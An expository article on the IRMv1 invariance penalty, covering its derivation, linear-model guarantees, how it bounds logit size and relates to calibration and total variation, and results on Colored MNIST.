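# The IRMv1 invariance penalty as a regulariser in non-linear neural networks

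## The IRMv1 penalty and what is proved for linear models

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed IRMv1, a penalty on a gradient that is added to a model's training loss when the data come from several sources. The penalty is meant to make the model rely on patterns that hold in every source and ignore those that change between sources. It looks like a regulariser, a term added to a loss to limit how a model can fit its training data. For a non-linear neural network, it is far from obvious what, if anything, the penalty restricts.

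The IRMv1 penalty can restrain a network a great deal or not at all, depending on whether the network still makes training errors, how heavily the penalty is weighted, and when in training it is introduced. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) showed that the method reduces to ordinary training once a model overfits. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) showed for small models that increasing the weight can shrink a feature's influence gradually or remove the feature at a definite threshold, depending on the penalty's form. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proved that a heavy IRMv1 penalty from the first step keeps a small convolutional network from learning any features. After enough ordinary training, the same penalty strengthens the useful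 features and weakens the misleading ones.

### Environments and ordinary training

Suppose we train a network to tell cows from camels on photographs from two countries. Each country is an environment, meaning a data source or condition with its own distribution of examples. Green pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from the first country and 90% of those from the second. A cow's shape is called an invariant feature because it has the same relation to the label "cow" in both countries, while the green background, whose relation to the label changes, is called a spurious feature.

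Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the pictures and minimises the average loss over all of them. A green background helps a lot in both countries, so a network trained with ERM uses it and then fails on a cow standing on a beach. Pooling discards the difference between 80% and 90%, which is the only clue in the data that green is unreliable.

Arjovsky and colleagues also give a numerical version, which Lopez-Paz (2026) still uses in *Against All Likelihood*. An input $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The target is $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$, where the noise also has variance $\sigma^2$, and a second input is $X_2 = Y + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 1. So $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect. The two environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. Least squares on both inputs gives $X_1$ the coefficient $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the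 coefficient $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. These are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second, so nearly all the weight is on the effect. Least squares on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment, but its training error is larger.

### From a two-level problem to one gradient

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, turns that observation into a training problem. Split the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which acts on those features. Write $R^e$ for the expected loss in environment $e$. IRM looks for

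$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The goal is to find the features with the lowest loss among those for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. The problem has two levels because every constraint contains its own minimisation. Checking a single candidate $\Phi$ would require training an optimal classifier separately for each environment.

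IRMv1 replaces IRM's bilevel problem with an objective that a standard optimiser can handle. If $w$ is linear and the loss is squared error, the best classifier for environment $e$ has the closed form $w_e = E[\Phi\Phi^\top]^{-1}E[\Phi Y]$. The obvious penalty is the squared distance between $w$ and $w_e$, but it can diverge near the correct solution. In the numerical example, take $\Phi = (X_1, cX_2)$ and $w = (1,0)$, so that $c$ controls how much of the spurious input gets through. The penalty should be zero at the correct solution, $c=0$. But as $c$ shrinks towards zero, the second coefficient of $w_e$ grows without bound, and the distance goes to infinity. Multiplying the difference $w - w_e$ by the matrix $E[\Phi\Phi^\top]$ fixes this. In the example, the penalty becomes $c^2\sigma^4$, a parabola in $c$ with its minimum at $c=0$.

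An optimiser can still shrink the penalty without changing any predictions. For example, halving the representation and doubling the classifier cuts the penalty to a quarter, and repeating this pushes it towards zero. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix $w$ and search over $\Phi$ only. In principle this loses no generality, since $\Phi$ can absorb any invertible change to $w$. They also prove that for linear predictors $w$ can be a single number, which they set to 1. The representation then outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a dummy scale that multiplies all of the network's outputs.

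For squared loss, the penalty at this stage equals a quarter of the squared gradient of $R^e$ with respect to $w$. A gradient exists for other losses too, including the cross-entropy loss common in classification, and this gives the final form:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[\,R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole network, $R^e(\Phi)$ is its expected loss in environment $e$, and $\nabla_{w|w=1}$ is the derivative with respect to the output scale $w$, taken at $w=1$. The second term is the penalty, with weight $\lambda \ge 0$, and setting $\lambda=0$ gives back ERM. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* why the gradient is the right quantity to penalise. Squared loss and cross-entropy are both convex in $w$, so a zero derivative at $w=1$ means that no other scale would give a lower expected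 loss in that environment.

With squared loss the derivative is $2E[\Phi(\Phi - Y)]$, which is zero when the network's error is uncorrelated with its output. For a predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ in the numerical example, this condition reads

$$\sigma^2\,(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2=0.$$

With a single environment, the penalty is zero on an ellipse of solutions that includes the ordinary least-squares solution. With two environments that have different $\sigma^2$, both the bracket and $b^2$ must be zero, which leaves only $X_1$ by itself and the constant zero predictor. Both have zero penalty, as the zero predictor always does, but predicting zero doubles the expected squared error. A very large $\lambda$ therefore singles out the invariant predictor here only because the objective also includes the ERM term.

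### Two meanings of "linear"

IRMv1 always assumes a linear classifier. However deep the network that computes $\Phi$, the classifier only multiplies its output by a number. Most of the theorems also assume that the inputs are a linear mixture of underlying features and that $\Phi$ is a matrix, which makes the whole model linear, so they don't cover every network trained with IRMv1.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that when the representation is unrestricted, fixing the classifier to a single number admits exactly the same predictors as allowing a linear classifier of any dimension. Both admit every predictor that full IRM admits, but they can also admit others. Full IRM requires that no function of the features does better than the predictor in any environment, whereas the IRMv1 condition requires only that no rescaling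 of the predictor does. For example, a network that outputs zero everywhere meets the IRMv1 condition even where the average label is not zero and a constant guess would do better. Kamath and colleagues found that such extra predictors can matter even when the input is only two bits.

### What the linear theorems guarantee

The original guarantee concerns data in which $Y$ is a linear function of hidden invariant features plus zero-mean noise that is independent of those features. The input is a linear mixture of the invariant features and spurious ones, which may correlate with the noise in any way. The input has $d$ dimensions, and the matrix $\Phi$ has rank $r$, so it keeps $r$ of them. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that if one classifier on $\Phi$ is optimal in all the training environments, it is optimal in every possible environment, provided that there are more than $d - r + d/r$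 training environments and they lie in "linear general position".

That last condition requires the environments to differ enough from one another. For every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors $E[X^eX^{e\top}]x - E[X^e\epsilon^e]$, one for each environment, must span more than $d-r$ dimensions, where $\epsilon^e$ is the noise. Each new environment then removes one degree of freedom from the set of solutions. Two random halves of one dataset would not count as two environments, because they share a distribution. Apart from such cases the condition is mild, because the matrices that violate it form a set of measure zero.

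The theorem's requirement on the number of environments is hard to meet. With ten invariant and ten spurious inputs, a representation that keeps all ten invariant dimensions needs more than 12 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues ran simulations of that size with only three, and IRMv1 still recovered the true weights better than ERM in every condition, mostly by orders of magnitude. In the two-input example above, the theorem requires more than three environments, but two were enough in the algebra. The bound is therefore sufficient but often far from necessary. Arjovsky and colleagues reported that they tried to find a similar condition for non-linear representations but could not find one they could prove.

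Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found an exact threshold on the number of training environments for a classification problem with labels $\pm 1$ and unlimited data. The invariant features follow a Gaussian distribution whose mean depends only on the label, and the $d_e$ spurious features follow a Gaussian whose mean and variance also depend on the environment. The input is a linear function of all these features. Under mild conditions on the environments, the optimal IRM predictor uses all the invariant features and no spurious ones if and only if the number of training environments exceeds $d_e$.

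The proof shows that below the threshold, when there are no more environments than spurious dimensions, some combination of the spurious features has the same ratio of mean to variance in every training environment. The best coefficient on that combination is then also the same across them, so the combination satisfies the IRM constraint. It also helps predict the training labels, so including it lowers the loss, and the optimum includes it. If the spurious features are predictive enough, a solution that uses only them can make fewer errors in the training environments than the invariant predictor. Photograph datasets are likely to fall below the threshold, because backgrounds vary in a great many ways and environments are few.

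Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that the 2019 theorem does not connect the rank of $\Phi$ to the training objective, so it guarantees nothing about the solution that training will reach. This objection seems right. Their own result is also limited, because it describes the exact constraint, which corresponds to an infinite $\lambda$, while training always uses a finite $\lambda$.

Ahuja and colleagues compared ERM and IRM with finite samples. When the label causes some of the inputs, or a hidden factor affects both, ERM stays biased even with infinite data. In these cases, a version of IRM that keeps the squared gradient below a tolerance $\epsilon$ gets within a distance of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right predictor, with a number of examples that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. This holds for linear and polynomial models if the number of environments is of order $n^p$, where $n$ is the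 number of inputs and $p$ is the polynomial degree. When only the distribution of inputs changes between environments, and not their relation to the label, both methods approach the same solution and neither has a clear advantage.

*On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization* (Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) proves another guarantee for linear models, this time for squared loss and again with more than $d_e$ environments. It also bounds the penalty in terms of the excess loss, which is the loss an environment would save by switching to its own best classifier. Up to a constant, the penalty is at least the excess loss times the smallest eigenvalue of $E[\Phi\Phi^\top]$ and at most the excess loss times the largest. If the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the penalty can be close to zero while the excess loss is large.

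The parabola from the derivation shows this. At $c = 0.01$ and $\sigma^2=10$ the penalty is only 0.01, even though the representation is not invariant and the environment's own best classifier would cut the squared error by about 9. This does no harm here, because the classifier $(1,0)$ ignores the spurious input. But Rosenfeld and colleagues give a counterexample with logistic loss and a non-linear representation, where the penalty is arbitrarily small and the predictor goes back to using the spurious features on unfamiliar data. Khezeli and colleagues traced that failure to the same near-zero eigenvalue.

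When the network's output is a single number, as in IRMv1 for regression, the two eigenvalues coincide and the bounds become an equality. The penalty is then four times the mean squared output, multiplied by the amount that the best rescaling of the output would reduce the loss. The penalty is therefore small when the outputs are small, even if they are badly scaled.

IRMv1's results are mixed even on fully linear data. Khezeli and colleagues ran small test problems with five invariant features, five spurious ones and three environments, which are too few for the guarantees to apply. On a regression task, IRMv1 had a squared error of 0.11 in the least noisy environment, compared with 1.52 for ERM and 0.05 for a model trained on data with the spurious correlation removed by shuffling. On one classification task, its error rate was 22%, compared with nearly 50% for ERM, but rotating the inputs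 raised IRMv1's error rate to 44%. The linear theorems also hold for rotated inputs, so they do not explain that increase. The optimisation may be the cause, because the IRMv1 objective is non-convex even for linear models, and where training ends can depend on where it starts. Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of IRM, now writes that the evidence for IRM over ERM "was limited".

### Three things "regulariser" can mean

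Arjovsky and colleagues call $\lambda$ a regulariser that balances predictive power against invariance. This description does not specify what the penalty limits, and people who use the word "regulariser" usually mean one of three effects. Weight decay, which adds a multiple of the squared parameters to the loss, is a useful comparison for each.

One effect is on the size of a classifier's logits, which are its raw outputs before they become probabilities. Lopez-Paz points out that cross-entropy training keeps inflating logits even after the network classifies every training example correctly. Weight decay constantly counteracts this by shrinking the parameters, while the IRMv1 penalty depends on the parameters only through the outputs and vanishes wherever rescaling them would no longer change the loss.

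Weight decay and the IRMv1 penalty also differ in their effect on overfitting to the training sample, measured by the gap between the loss on the training examples and the loss on fresh examples from the same environments. Weight decay discourages memorising individual examples, since that usually takes large weights. The IRMv1 penalty depends only on an average over each environment, and under squared loss it is zero for a network that reproduces every training label exactly. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) describes IRMv1 as prone to overfitting, but this refers to overfitting to a limited set of environments through spurious features, which more examples from the same environments would not obviously cure.

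The remaining effect is on which features the network uses, which is the effect IRM was designed to have. In the model of Wang and colleagues, weight decay penalises a feature's parameters whether or not the feature varies between environments, whereas an invariance term penalises them in proportion to how much the feature varies, and so does not penalise a perfectly stable feature.

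## How the penalty acts on the size of a network's outputs

The IRMv1 penalty is a derivative with respect to the output scale, so of the three effects, it seems most likely to limit extreme outputs. For classifiers, it does this only where the network makes mistakes, by holding the logits near a finite size that depends on how often the network is wrong. Where the network makes no mistakes, the penalty falls towards zero as the logits grow, which adds to the pressure from ordinary training to make them larger.

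### The penalty for common losses

Suppose a network has to choose between two labels, $y=0$ and $y=1$, and outputs one logit $f$. It gives label 1 the probability $\sigma(f)=1/(1+e^{-f})$. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two labels, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. If a scale $w$ multiplies the logit, the loss on one example is

$$-y\log\sigma(wf)-(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(wf)\big).$$

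The derivative with respect to $w$ is $(\sigma(wf)-y)f$, a form that Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, also derive. Setting $w=1$, averaging over an environment and squaring gives the penalty for that environment:

$$D^2,\qquad D=E\big[(\sigma(f)-y)\,f\big].$$

With squared loss, the penalty is $4\,(E[(f-y)f])^2$. With more than two classes, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply every logit by the same $w$. The penalty for cross-entropy is then $\big(E[\sum_k p_k z_k - z_y]\big)^2$, where $z_k$ and $p_k$ are the logit and probability of class $k$ and $z_y$ is the logit of the true class.

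The sign of $D$ shows whether the outputs are too large or too small in magnitude. The environment's loss would fall if all the outputs were multiplied by a number slightly below 1 when $D$ is positive, or slightly above 1 when $D$ is negative.

The same derivative appears in temperature scaling, a method for correcting overconfident networks that *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made popular. After training, one multiplies all the logits by a single number, chosen to minimise cross-entropy on fresh labelled examples. Mattei and Loureiro prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) that the derivative when this number is 1 equals the actual average loss minus the average loss expected under the network's own probabilities. Take a network that always assigns 99% probability to its prediction and is right 90% of the time. Its actual loss is 0.47 and its expected loss is 0.056,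 so $D$ is 0.41 and the penalty is 0.17.

Mattei and Loureiro also prove that a single finite scale gives the lowest loss if the network makes at least one error, and that the loss keeps falling as the scale grows if it makes none. The first result holds only if the logits favour the true label on average. Otherwise, no positive scale gives a lower loss than shrinking the outputs to zero.

Temperature scaling never changes which label the network chooses. With only one environment, a network could usually remove the IRMv1 penalty by rescaling its last layer, without changing its features or decisions. Several environments make this harder because one scale has to suit them all. If their best scales differ, rescaling cannot bring the penalty to zero unless it also brings the outputs to zero. The network then has to change what it computes, which is how a condition on output size affects which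 features it uses.

### A model with one number

The smallest useful model has a single adjustable number. A predictor looks at one cue, such as the colour of the background, chooses a label, and always gives that label a logit of size $m$. It is right with frequency $a$. Its stated probability is $\sigma(m)$, so $D=m(\sigma(m)-a)$ and the penalty is

$$m^2\,(\sigma(m)-a)^2.$$

The figures below for this model and its extensions are direct calculations from the formula, and no published paper is their source.

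For $a=0.9$, the penalty is zero at $m=0$ and at $m=\ln 9\approx 2.20$, where the predicted probability is also 0.9. Between these points it rises to a local maximum of 0.029 at $m\approx0.91$. Past 2.20 it grows roughly as $m^2/100$, reaching about 1.0 at $m=10$. Minimising the penalty alone therefore moves the output towards zero if $m$ starts below 0.91 and towards 2.20 if $m$ starts above it.

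The ordinary loss is also lowest at $m=2.20$, so the best value of $m$ is the same for every $\lambda$, but $\lambda$ affects whether training reaches it. Up to about $\lambda=6$, the loss is steep enough to carry $m$ over the hill. With a larger $\lambda$, gradient descent that starts near zero and takes small steps stops before crossing it. At $\lambda=100$ it stops at $m\approx0.013$, where the predicted probability is 50.3% for a cue that is right 90% of the time.

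| How often the cue is right | Top of the hill | Non-zero logit with no penalty | Penalty at a logit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.52 | 1.10 | 6.2 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 2.20 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 1.23 | 4.60 | 0.0099 |
| 99.9% | 1.27 | 6.91 | 0.00009 |
| 100% | 1.28 | none | 0.0000002 |

For large logits, the penalty is close to $m^2(1-a)^2$, so cutting the error rate, $1-a$, by a factor of ten cuts the penalty on these logits by a factor of about a hundred.

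When a network fits every training example ($a=1$), the penalty cannot be relied on to limit the size of its outputs. The penalty becomes $(m/(1+e^m))^2$, which peaks at about 0.078 near $m=1.28$ and then falls towards zero, reaching about $2\times10^{-7}$ at $m=10$. Once a logit is past 1.28, making it more extreme lowers the penalty.

Qiao and Low reach a more favourable conclusion from nearly the same algebra. For an environment with one example, they show that the penalty multiplies the ordinary gradient by a coefficient that turns negative once the logit passes a threshold, so training pushes the logit back down. They argue that a strong penalty generally prevents high predicted probabilities and the overconfident memorising of noisy labels. But the coefficient is negative only over a limited range, which at $\lambda=100$ runs from a logit of about 0.01 to about 1.26. Near a logit of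 3 the coefficient is about 54, so the example moves towards extreme confidence about 54 times as fast as in ordinary training. Qiao and Low do describe the negative range as a hill, and conjecture that only patterns that work for most of the data get across it, but their conclusion applies only to examples whose logits stay below the top of that range.

Under squared loss, with labels $\pm1$, outputs of size $m$ and accuracy $a$, the penalty is $4m^2(m-(2a-1))^2$. At $a=1$ it is zero at $m=1$, the correct output, and 32,400 at $m=10$. In regression, the penalty still restrains large outputs when the network fits the data perfectly, because overshooting a target increases squared loss, whereas logistic loss has no target to overshoot.

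The sample-size guarantee of Ahuja and colleagues assumes a bound on the derivative of each example's loss with respect to the scale. Cross-entropy satisfies this if every network under consideration has bounded outputs. The number of examples required grows as the fourth power of the bound, so doubling the largest allowed logit multiplies that number by about sixteen. A practitioner who wants to use the guarantee therefore has to limit the logits by some means other than the penalty.

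### Two environments

The next example has two environments, and the predictor can use either colour or shape as a cue. Colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second, while shape does so 75% of the time in both.

For colour, the penalty is zero at $m=\ln4\approx1.39$ in the first environment and at $m=\ln9\approx2.20$ in the second, so no non-zero $m$ makes it zero in both. For shape, the penalty is zero in both environments at $m=\ln3\approx1.10$.

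Ordinary training favours colour, because colour alone reaches a loss of 0.423 at $m=1.73$, compared with 0.562 for shape alone. The penalty on colour at that point is only 0.0075, so shape alone becomes the better choice only when $\lambda$ reaches about 19.5. These figures average the losses and penalties over the two environments. Summing them instead gives the same threshold, because it doubles both the loss and the penalty.

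For a cue that varies between environments, the penalty has little effect on output size until the predictor does better with almost no output. When a predictor can use only colour, its best logit falls from 1.73 at $\lambda=0$ to about 1.65 at $\lambda=37$, then drops to about 0.04 just beyond that.

Comparing shape alone with colour alone leaves out predictors that combine them. If the two cues' errors are independent given the label, adding a small colour logit to the shape-only solution initially lowers the loss by about 0.26 per unit of colour logit. The penalty starts at zero and at first grows much more slowly, because it is a square. A small enough colour logit therefore lowers the sum of the loss and the weighted penalty at every finite $\lambda$. Even at $\lambda=10{,}000$, the best predictor close to the shape-only one gives colour a logit of about 0.02.

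Kamath and colleagues solved this example for squared loss with both cues available and labels $\pm1$. ERM outputs 0.89 when shape and colour agree, and 0.31 in the direction of colour when they disagree. The predictor with the lowest loss among those with zero penalty outputs 0.5 in the direction of shape in both cases. Its outputs are smaller than ERM's when the cues agree and larger when they disagree, so even a penalty that works as intended may not shrink every output.

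Kamath and colleagues describe IRM as extremely fragile to sampling. With 1,000 examples per environment, the measured frequency for shape typically differs from 75% by about 1.4 percentage points, and by different amounts in the two environments. Shape then has no non-zero logit with exactly zero penalty either. In a typical draw of that size, a $\lambda$ above roughly 1,200 would give an output near zero a lower training objective than using shape. A very heavy penalty can therefore suppress a perfectly stable cue because of sampling noise alone.

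### What the average hides

Every logit has the same size in the one-number model, but a real network can give different examples logits of different sizes. The penalty depends only on the combined effect of these logits in each environment.

The calculation is easier with labels $\pm1$, which Chen and colleagues use. Let $z$ be the logit times the label, so that $z$ is positive when the network is right. Each example contributes $-z/(1+e^{z})$ to the average $D$. A correct example contributes between $-0.278$ and 0, with the most negative value at $z=1.28$. A wrong example contributes a positive amount that grows almost in proportion to the size of its logit.

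These contributions can cancel. Suppose a network classifies 99% of an environment's examples correctly with logits of magnitude 1.28, and the other 1% incorrectly with logits of magnitude near 27.6. The correct examples contribute $0.99\times(-0.278)=-0.276$ and the incorrect ones $0.01\times27.6=0.276$, so the penalty is zero. The network assigns the true label a probability of only 78% on the examples it gets right, and about one in a trillion on those it gets wrong. A predictor with the same accuracy that always assigns 99% to its predicted label also has zero penalty, but the network's average loss is 0.52, over nine times that predictor's 0.056.

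A penalty of zero still limits how confident the wrong predictions can be on average. Each correct example can offset at most 0.278, so if 10% of the examples are wrong, the wrong ones can contribute an average of at most 2.5 each. This limit rises to 27.6 at an error rate of 1% and to about 278 at 0.1%. The logits of correct examples can be arbitrarily large, because they contribute almost nothing at that size.

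The gradient shows what a heavy penalty does to individual examples. For any network, adding the penalty multiplies each example's ordinary gradient by

$$1+2\lambda D\,\big(1-z\,\sigma(z)\big).$$

Here $D$ is the average for the whole environment, so Chen and colleagues describe the penalty as re-weighting the ERM gradient during training. The bracket is positive for $z$ below 1.28 and negative above it. When the environment is overconfident, $D$ is positive, and the penalty acts as one would want a regulariser to, speeding up the correction of mistakes and slowing or reversing the growth of large correct logits.

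When the environment is underconfident, $D$ is negative and both effects change direction. At $\lambda=100$, a $D$ below $-0.005$ reverses the gradient on every misclassified example, so training makes the network more confident in those errors. It also makes confident correct predictions more confident. Both changes spread the logits out, which brings $D$ back towards zero. A network flexible enough to treat examples separately can thus reduce the penalty without being regularised in the usual sense.

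How a program estimates the penalty also affects the outputs. Training uses small random batches, and the square of a batch's average gradient is larger, in expectation, than the square of the true average. The excess is the variance of the per-example gradients divided by the batch size, which in the one-number model is $m^2a(1-a)/b$ for a batch of $b$ examples. At $a=0.9$, $m=2.20$ and $b=100$ it is about 0.004. If an implementation squared a single batch's gradient, this term would pull the outputs towards zero whenever the cue is sometimes wrong, restraining them more than the IRMv1 formula does. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid it by multiplying the gradients from two independent batches, which gives the right value on average.

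### Why zero penalty is weaker than calibration

In the one-number model, a non-zero logit has zero penalty exactly when the stated probability matches the frequency of being right. This condition is similar to calibration, but less strict than the definition in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021). That definition requires that, for every probability $\alpha$ a classifier outputs, a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples given that probability have label 1. Calibration across several environments requires this in each environment.

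A calibrated classifier always has zero penalty, because $\sigma(f)-y$ then averages to zero at every value of the logit. A classifier with zero penalty can still be miscalibrated, because the penalty depends only on the average calibration error weighted by the logit. Errors at different logits can cancel, as in the example with 1% of confident mistakes. Errors at a logit of zero have no weight, so if a network outputs zero on a group of examples of which 90% have label 1, the group adds nothing to the penalty, even though the predicted probability of label 1 is only 50%.

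The penalty detects the kind of failure that Wald and colleagues use to motivate their work. If a classifier gives every patient in two hospitals a 90% chance of being ill, but the true rates are 85% in one hospital and 95% in the other, the penalty is 0.012 in each. If the hospitals are pooled in equal numbers, the penalty is zero because the pooled rate is 90%. Computing the penalty separately for each hospital therefore detects errors that would cancel in the pooled data, but it still misses errors that cancel within a hospital.

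The difference matters for invariance as well as for the accuracy of predicted probabilities. Wald and colleagues prove that a classifier calibrated in every training environment is invariant across them, meaning that a given output corresponds to the same label frequency in each. Conversely, any invariant classifier can be calibrated by transforming its outputs, without increasing its squared error. Because IRMv1 can accept predictors that are not invariant, they propose training directly for calibration in each environment.

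Statisticians have long used a test close to the IRMv1 condition. Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling back to David Cox, who in 1958 tested a binary classifier's probabilities by fitting one scale and checking whether it equals 1. They write that a scale of 1 implies perfect calibration, which holds if the true probabilities are a rescaling of the stated ones, as Cox's model assumes. The confident mistakes above violate that assumption.

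The penalty may still improve calibration in practice. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) found that calibration in an unseen environment improved as $\lambda$ rose.

### The total-variation reading

Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, relate the penalty to a different family of regularisers, those based on total variation. The total variation of a function is the size of its gradient added up over its whole domain. Image-denoising methods minimise it because noise makes an image vary sharply over short distances. An older variant squares the size of the gradient before adding it up, and Lai and Wang argue that IRMv1 has this squared form.

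Their derivation lets the classifier $w$ vary with the environment. A probability distribution over environments then gives a distribution over classifiers, and the sum over environments becomes an average over classifiers:

$$\min_\Phi\ E_w\big[R(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\,|\nabla_w R(w\circ\Phi)|^2\big].$$

The theorem behind this formula needs four conditions. Three are technical: there must be a measure on the environments, the classifier must be a measurable function of the environment, and the loss and its squared gradient must have finite averages. The fourth is much more demanding, because it requires that the representation be uncorrelated with the environment and that the environment affect the loss only through the classifier. A network that still passes on a colour cue will generally violate this condition, so the theorem describes the representation IRM is meant to find more than the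 one training starts from. The theorem also treats the classifier as a function of the environment, whereas IRMv1 in practice fixes the classifier at 1 and the data change between environments.

On this reading, the penalty smooths the loss as the classifier varies. Image denoising smooths the image itself, and the equivalent for a network would be to limit how sharply its output changes when its input changes slightly. The IRMv1 penalty does not do this, so the mathematics it shares with image denoising is not evidence that it reduces overfitting to individual examples.

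Lai and Wang propose a different penalty, which averages the absolute size of the gradient over environments and then squares the average. This version obeys the coarea formula, which expresses total variation as the combined size of a function's contours, so a function made of flat pieces has low total variation. They hope for a loss that stays flat as the environment changes. In the colour example at $m=1.39$, where the first environment has no penalty, IRMv1 averages to 0.0096 and the alternative to 0.0048. At $m=1.73$, where both environments miss by the same amount, both penalties are 0.0075. The alternative therefore gives a smaller penalty than IRMv1 when a predictor fits one environment exactly and misses the other. Both penalties are zero for the same predictors, so cancellation within an environment remains possible.

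Lai and Wang compared the new penalty with IRM over ten runs on each task. For detecting smiles in photographs of faces, test accuracy was 83.5% with the new penalty and 82.5% with IRM. For predicting house prices, the mean squared error on newer houses was 0.82 with IRM and 0.44 with both the new penalty and ERM. These experiments measured error on shifted data, so they do not show whether either penalty limits the size of the outputs.

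They also prove that no fixed $\lambda$ makes the alternative objective equivalent, in general, to minimising the worst loss over all environments. A suitable $\lambda$ exists if it can vary with the representation, but they give no practical way to compute it. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*, compute $\lambda$ from a second set of parameters, which they train to increase the penalty while the network is trained to reduce the whole objective. They prove that this procedure converges if the step at iteration $k$ has length $1/k^p$ with $p>1$. The lengths of these steps have a finite sum, so the parameters would converge whether or not they had reached a solution.

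## Colored MNIST: a small network with noisy labels

When Arjovsky and colleagues introduced IRMv1, they tried it on one non-linear problem, Colored MNIST, in which a small network classifies handwritten digits printed in misleading colours. A network trained with IRMv1 relies far less on colour than one trained with ERM, and it seems to memorise fewer training labels. The penalty explains the reduced reliance on colour, but the reduced memorisation may be due as much to the training schedule, which nearly switches off ordinary training partway through.

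### How the dataset is built

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flip that label with 25% probability to get the final label, which the network must predict. Finally, they colour images with final label 1 red and those with final label 0 green, but swap the colour with a probability that depends on the environment. That probability is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

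The shape of the digit therefore agrees with the final label 75% of the time in every environment, which makes it the invariant feature. Colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, as in the previous section's colour-and-shape example, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. A network that uses only colour gets 85% of the training images right on average and 10% of the test images. One that uses only shape can get 75% right in every environment.

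The released code splits 50,000 images equally between the two training environments and keeps 10,000 for the test environment. It shrinks each image from 28 by 28 pixels to 14 by 14.

### Why the label noise matters

A network that does not memorise individual images can be expected to get at most 85% of the training labels right. Colour is a more reliable cue than shape in both training environments, so the best rule follows colour even where the two disagree. With 50,000 images, sampling variation would account for only about 0.2 percentage points, so a training accuracy clearly above 85% is a sign of memorisation.

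The noise also keeps the penalty active, because a network that follows colour goes on making errors until it has memorised the flipped labels.

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, removed the label noise and left the colours as they were. In the test environment, ERM reached 92.7% accuracy and IRMv1 91.0%, while a network given only greyscale images reached 97.9%. Colour still misled both networks, and the penalty did not help. Choe and colleagues suggest that shape had become such a strong cue that the difference in colour between environments was too small to exploit. Another possible explanation is that the penalty had few errors to act on, since the IRMv1 network classified 98.3% of its training images correctly. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The two runs also differed in length, with 500 steps for ERM and 10,000 for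 IRMv1, which needed that many for its loss and penalty to stop falling.

### The original results

Arjovsky and colleagues used a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The released configuration has two hidden layers of 390 units and a single output, the logit. It has about 306,000 parameters, or six per training image, so it is large enough to memorise noisy labels if trained for long enough.

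Over ten runs, ERM averaged 86.6% accuracy in the training environments and 14.6% in the test environment, well below the 50% of random guessing. IRMv1 averaged 70.9% in training and 66.1% in the test environment. Arjovsky and colleagues also trained a network with ERM on greyscale images, so that it could not use colour. It reached 73.5% in training and 72.9% in the test environment, close to the 75% of the best possible invariant predictor.

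Two other groups obtained similar figures. Choe and colleagues used a smaller network, with 256 units per hidden layer and one logit for each label. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021) kept the original settings in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*.

| Training accuracy / test accuracy (%) | Arjovsky and colleagues | Krueger and colleagues | Choe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
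| ERM | 86.6 / 14.6 | 87.4 / 17.1 | 89.1 / 19.6 |
| IRMv1 | 70.9 / 66.1 | 70.8 / 66.9 | 71.4 / 67.6 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 / 72.9 | 73.5 / 73.0 | 76.6 / 71.6 |

All three ERM networks exceeded 85% training accuracy, so all three had begun to memorise labels. Of the three greyscale networks, only that of Choe and colleagues exceeded the 75% ceiling, and it was trained without a penalty. Choe and colleagues used about twice the learning rate of the released configuration, which may be why their network fitted more of the noise in the same number of steps.

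Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 at each value of the logit. The curves for the different environments lay closer together for the IRMv1 network than for ERM, but they still separated at the most extreme logits. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that too few images have such logits for the difference to be detectable during training. If so, the penalty had the least control over the most extreme outputs, which are the ones a regulariser should restrain most.

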